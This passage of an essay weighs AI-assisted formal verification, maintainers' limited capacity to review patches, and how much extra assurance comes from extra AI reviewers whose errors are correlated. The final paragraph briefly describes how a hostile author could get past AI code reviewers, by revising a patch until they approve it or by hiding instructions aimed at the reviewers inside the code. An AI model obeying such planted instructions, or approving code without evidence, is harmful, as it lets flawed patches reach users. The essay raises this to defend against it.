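A proof can also stop working when nobody has touched the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes an example in SPARK, whose prover finds much of each proof using hints in the code. Ochem had proved some routines that copy memory securely seven years earlier, but a newer version of the prover searches differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. An AI agent did it in about an hour, and later got the proof to work with a time limit of 120 seconds per check instead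 of 600.

This is a single case, and Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools. SPARK keeps the specification in the code alongside the hints, so someone also has to check that the agent changed only the hints. A simple program can do this.

### More work than maintainers can accept

A verified fix protects nobody until a maintainer accepts it and users install it. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Faster AI makes the queue of patches awaiting review longer. If a project receives ten good patches a week and can review only four, more than 300 will be waiting after a year. Even if it can review eight a week, more than 100 will be waiting.

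Many maintainers also distrust AI-written code, which is understandable after so many worthless AI reports. A proof could overcome some of that distrust if the maintainers write or approve the specification, but few have written a specification before. Metz reports in The New York Times that several start-ups are building AI to verify software in hours or days, but that someone must still specify how each program should behave.

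Software with good proofs has failed to attract users before. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified version of the protocol that secures web connections, but few people use it. To switch, developers would have to rewrite programs designed for its popular rival, OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* also describes a free-rider problem in which everyone who uses a library benefits from its verification, but the maintainers bear most of the cost.

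### What to pay for first

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if they only find and fix bugs faster. In a single month, Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers have the same tools and need only one bug that Mozilla missed. However, the fixed bugs are gone, and fewer will remain if developers fix bugs faster than they add them. Attackers also use only a small fraction of known flaws. Galois works on formal verification and has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument is strong for software that people update slowly, because they would need to install a verified version once instead of a new patch every month.

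One alternative is to verify a few critical components first. Kathleen Fisher, who led a DARPA programme on secure military vehicles, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that part of the skill is deciding how much proof each component needs. A small verified core can limit the damage from faults elsewhere in a system. On an autonomous helicopter in Fisher's programme, the verified kernel seL4 kept untrusted software from interfering with critical systems. Candidates for verification now include the database SQLite and curl's library, each with about 150,000 lines of code. The main objection is that attackers can target the code that remains unverified, such as a web browser with 50 million lines.

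A more ambitious plan is to have AI replace old software with verified rewrites. Developers could design the new code to be easy to prove correct, and could remove whole classes of flaws at once. But the new program has to do everything that users need from the old one, and often nobody has written that down. Banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a language with many incompatible versions. When researchers tried to define COBOL precisely in the 1990s, they covered about 40% of it. Without a definition of what the old program does, nobody can prove that the new one does the same.

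Funders could also pay maintainers and reviewers, which would address today's shortage directly and require no new technology. But a new reviewer may need years to learn a large project, and AI output can grow faster than any budget. The project also has to trust the people it takes on, and Jia Tan was a helpful contributor to xz for two years before inserting a backdoor. Even so, this funding should probably come first, because a verified component or rewrite also needs someone who knows the software to approve its specification.

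### When a second AI adds assurance

Projects short of reviewers will be tempted to let other AI systems do the checking. This helps if the second system returns evidence that people can check. If an AI reviews the faulty 64-byte bounds check and reports an offset and length that it wrongly accepts, anyone can test those values and confirm the fault. If the AI only reports that the function looks safe and gives no proof, the project has to trust the reviewer instead of the author.

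A project that acts only on evidence can benefit from ten AI reviewers even if only one of them is capable and honest. If it counts their votes instead, most of them have to be right.

In the xv6 project, one AI agent had spent two days revising a flawed plan for a proof. Two other agents reviewed the plan, and over about ten rounds the three found problems that none had found alone. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. The researchers did not have to trust any of the agents, because the proof assistant Rocq checked the finished proof.

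*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection. It acknowledges that an unsure person will usually say so, while an AI may silently approve, and it recommends requiring several agents to agree. That works well only if the agents make different mistakes.

Often they do not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured the correlation ρ between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For *n* judges, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as:

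```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

| Judges, on the same 400 pairs | Average accuracy | ρ | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

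When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, and two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so a second judge catches fewer than half of the first judge's errors. Adding weaker models made the group more diverse, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the best three.

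These judges compared answers rather than reviewing code, but code review shows a similar pattern. All eight models in the study by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 vulnerable changes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

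A different model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), combining a review by the same model with one by a different model caught more defects than two reviews by the same model. Small, cheap reviewers from another family gave no advantage. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents write many versions of the same program and let groups of three versions vote on each output. The versions shared faults, but voting made the results more reliable.

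All these figures are for honest mistakes. A hostile author with access to the reviewing models can keep revising a patch until they all approve it, or hide instructions to the reviewers in the code. So a project can let AI reviewers reject patches or choose which ones people read first, but it should not accept a patch to critical software on their approval alone. People should also read a random sample of the patches that the reviewers ranked as safe, in case the ranking would otherwise keep them from reading a bad one.
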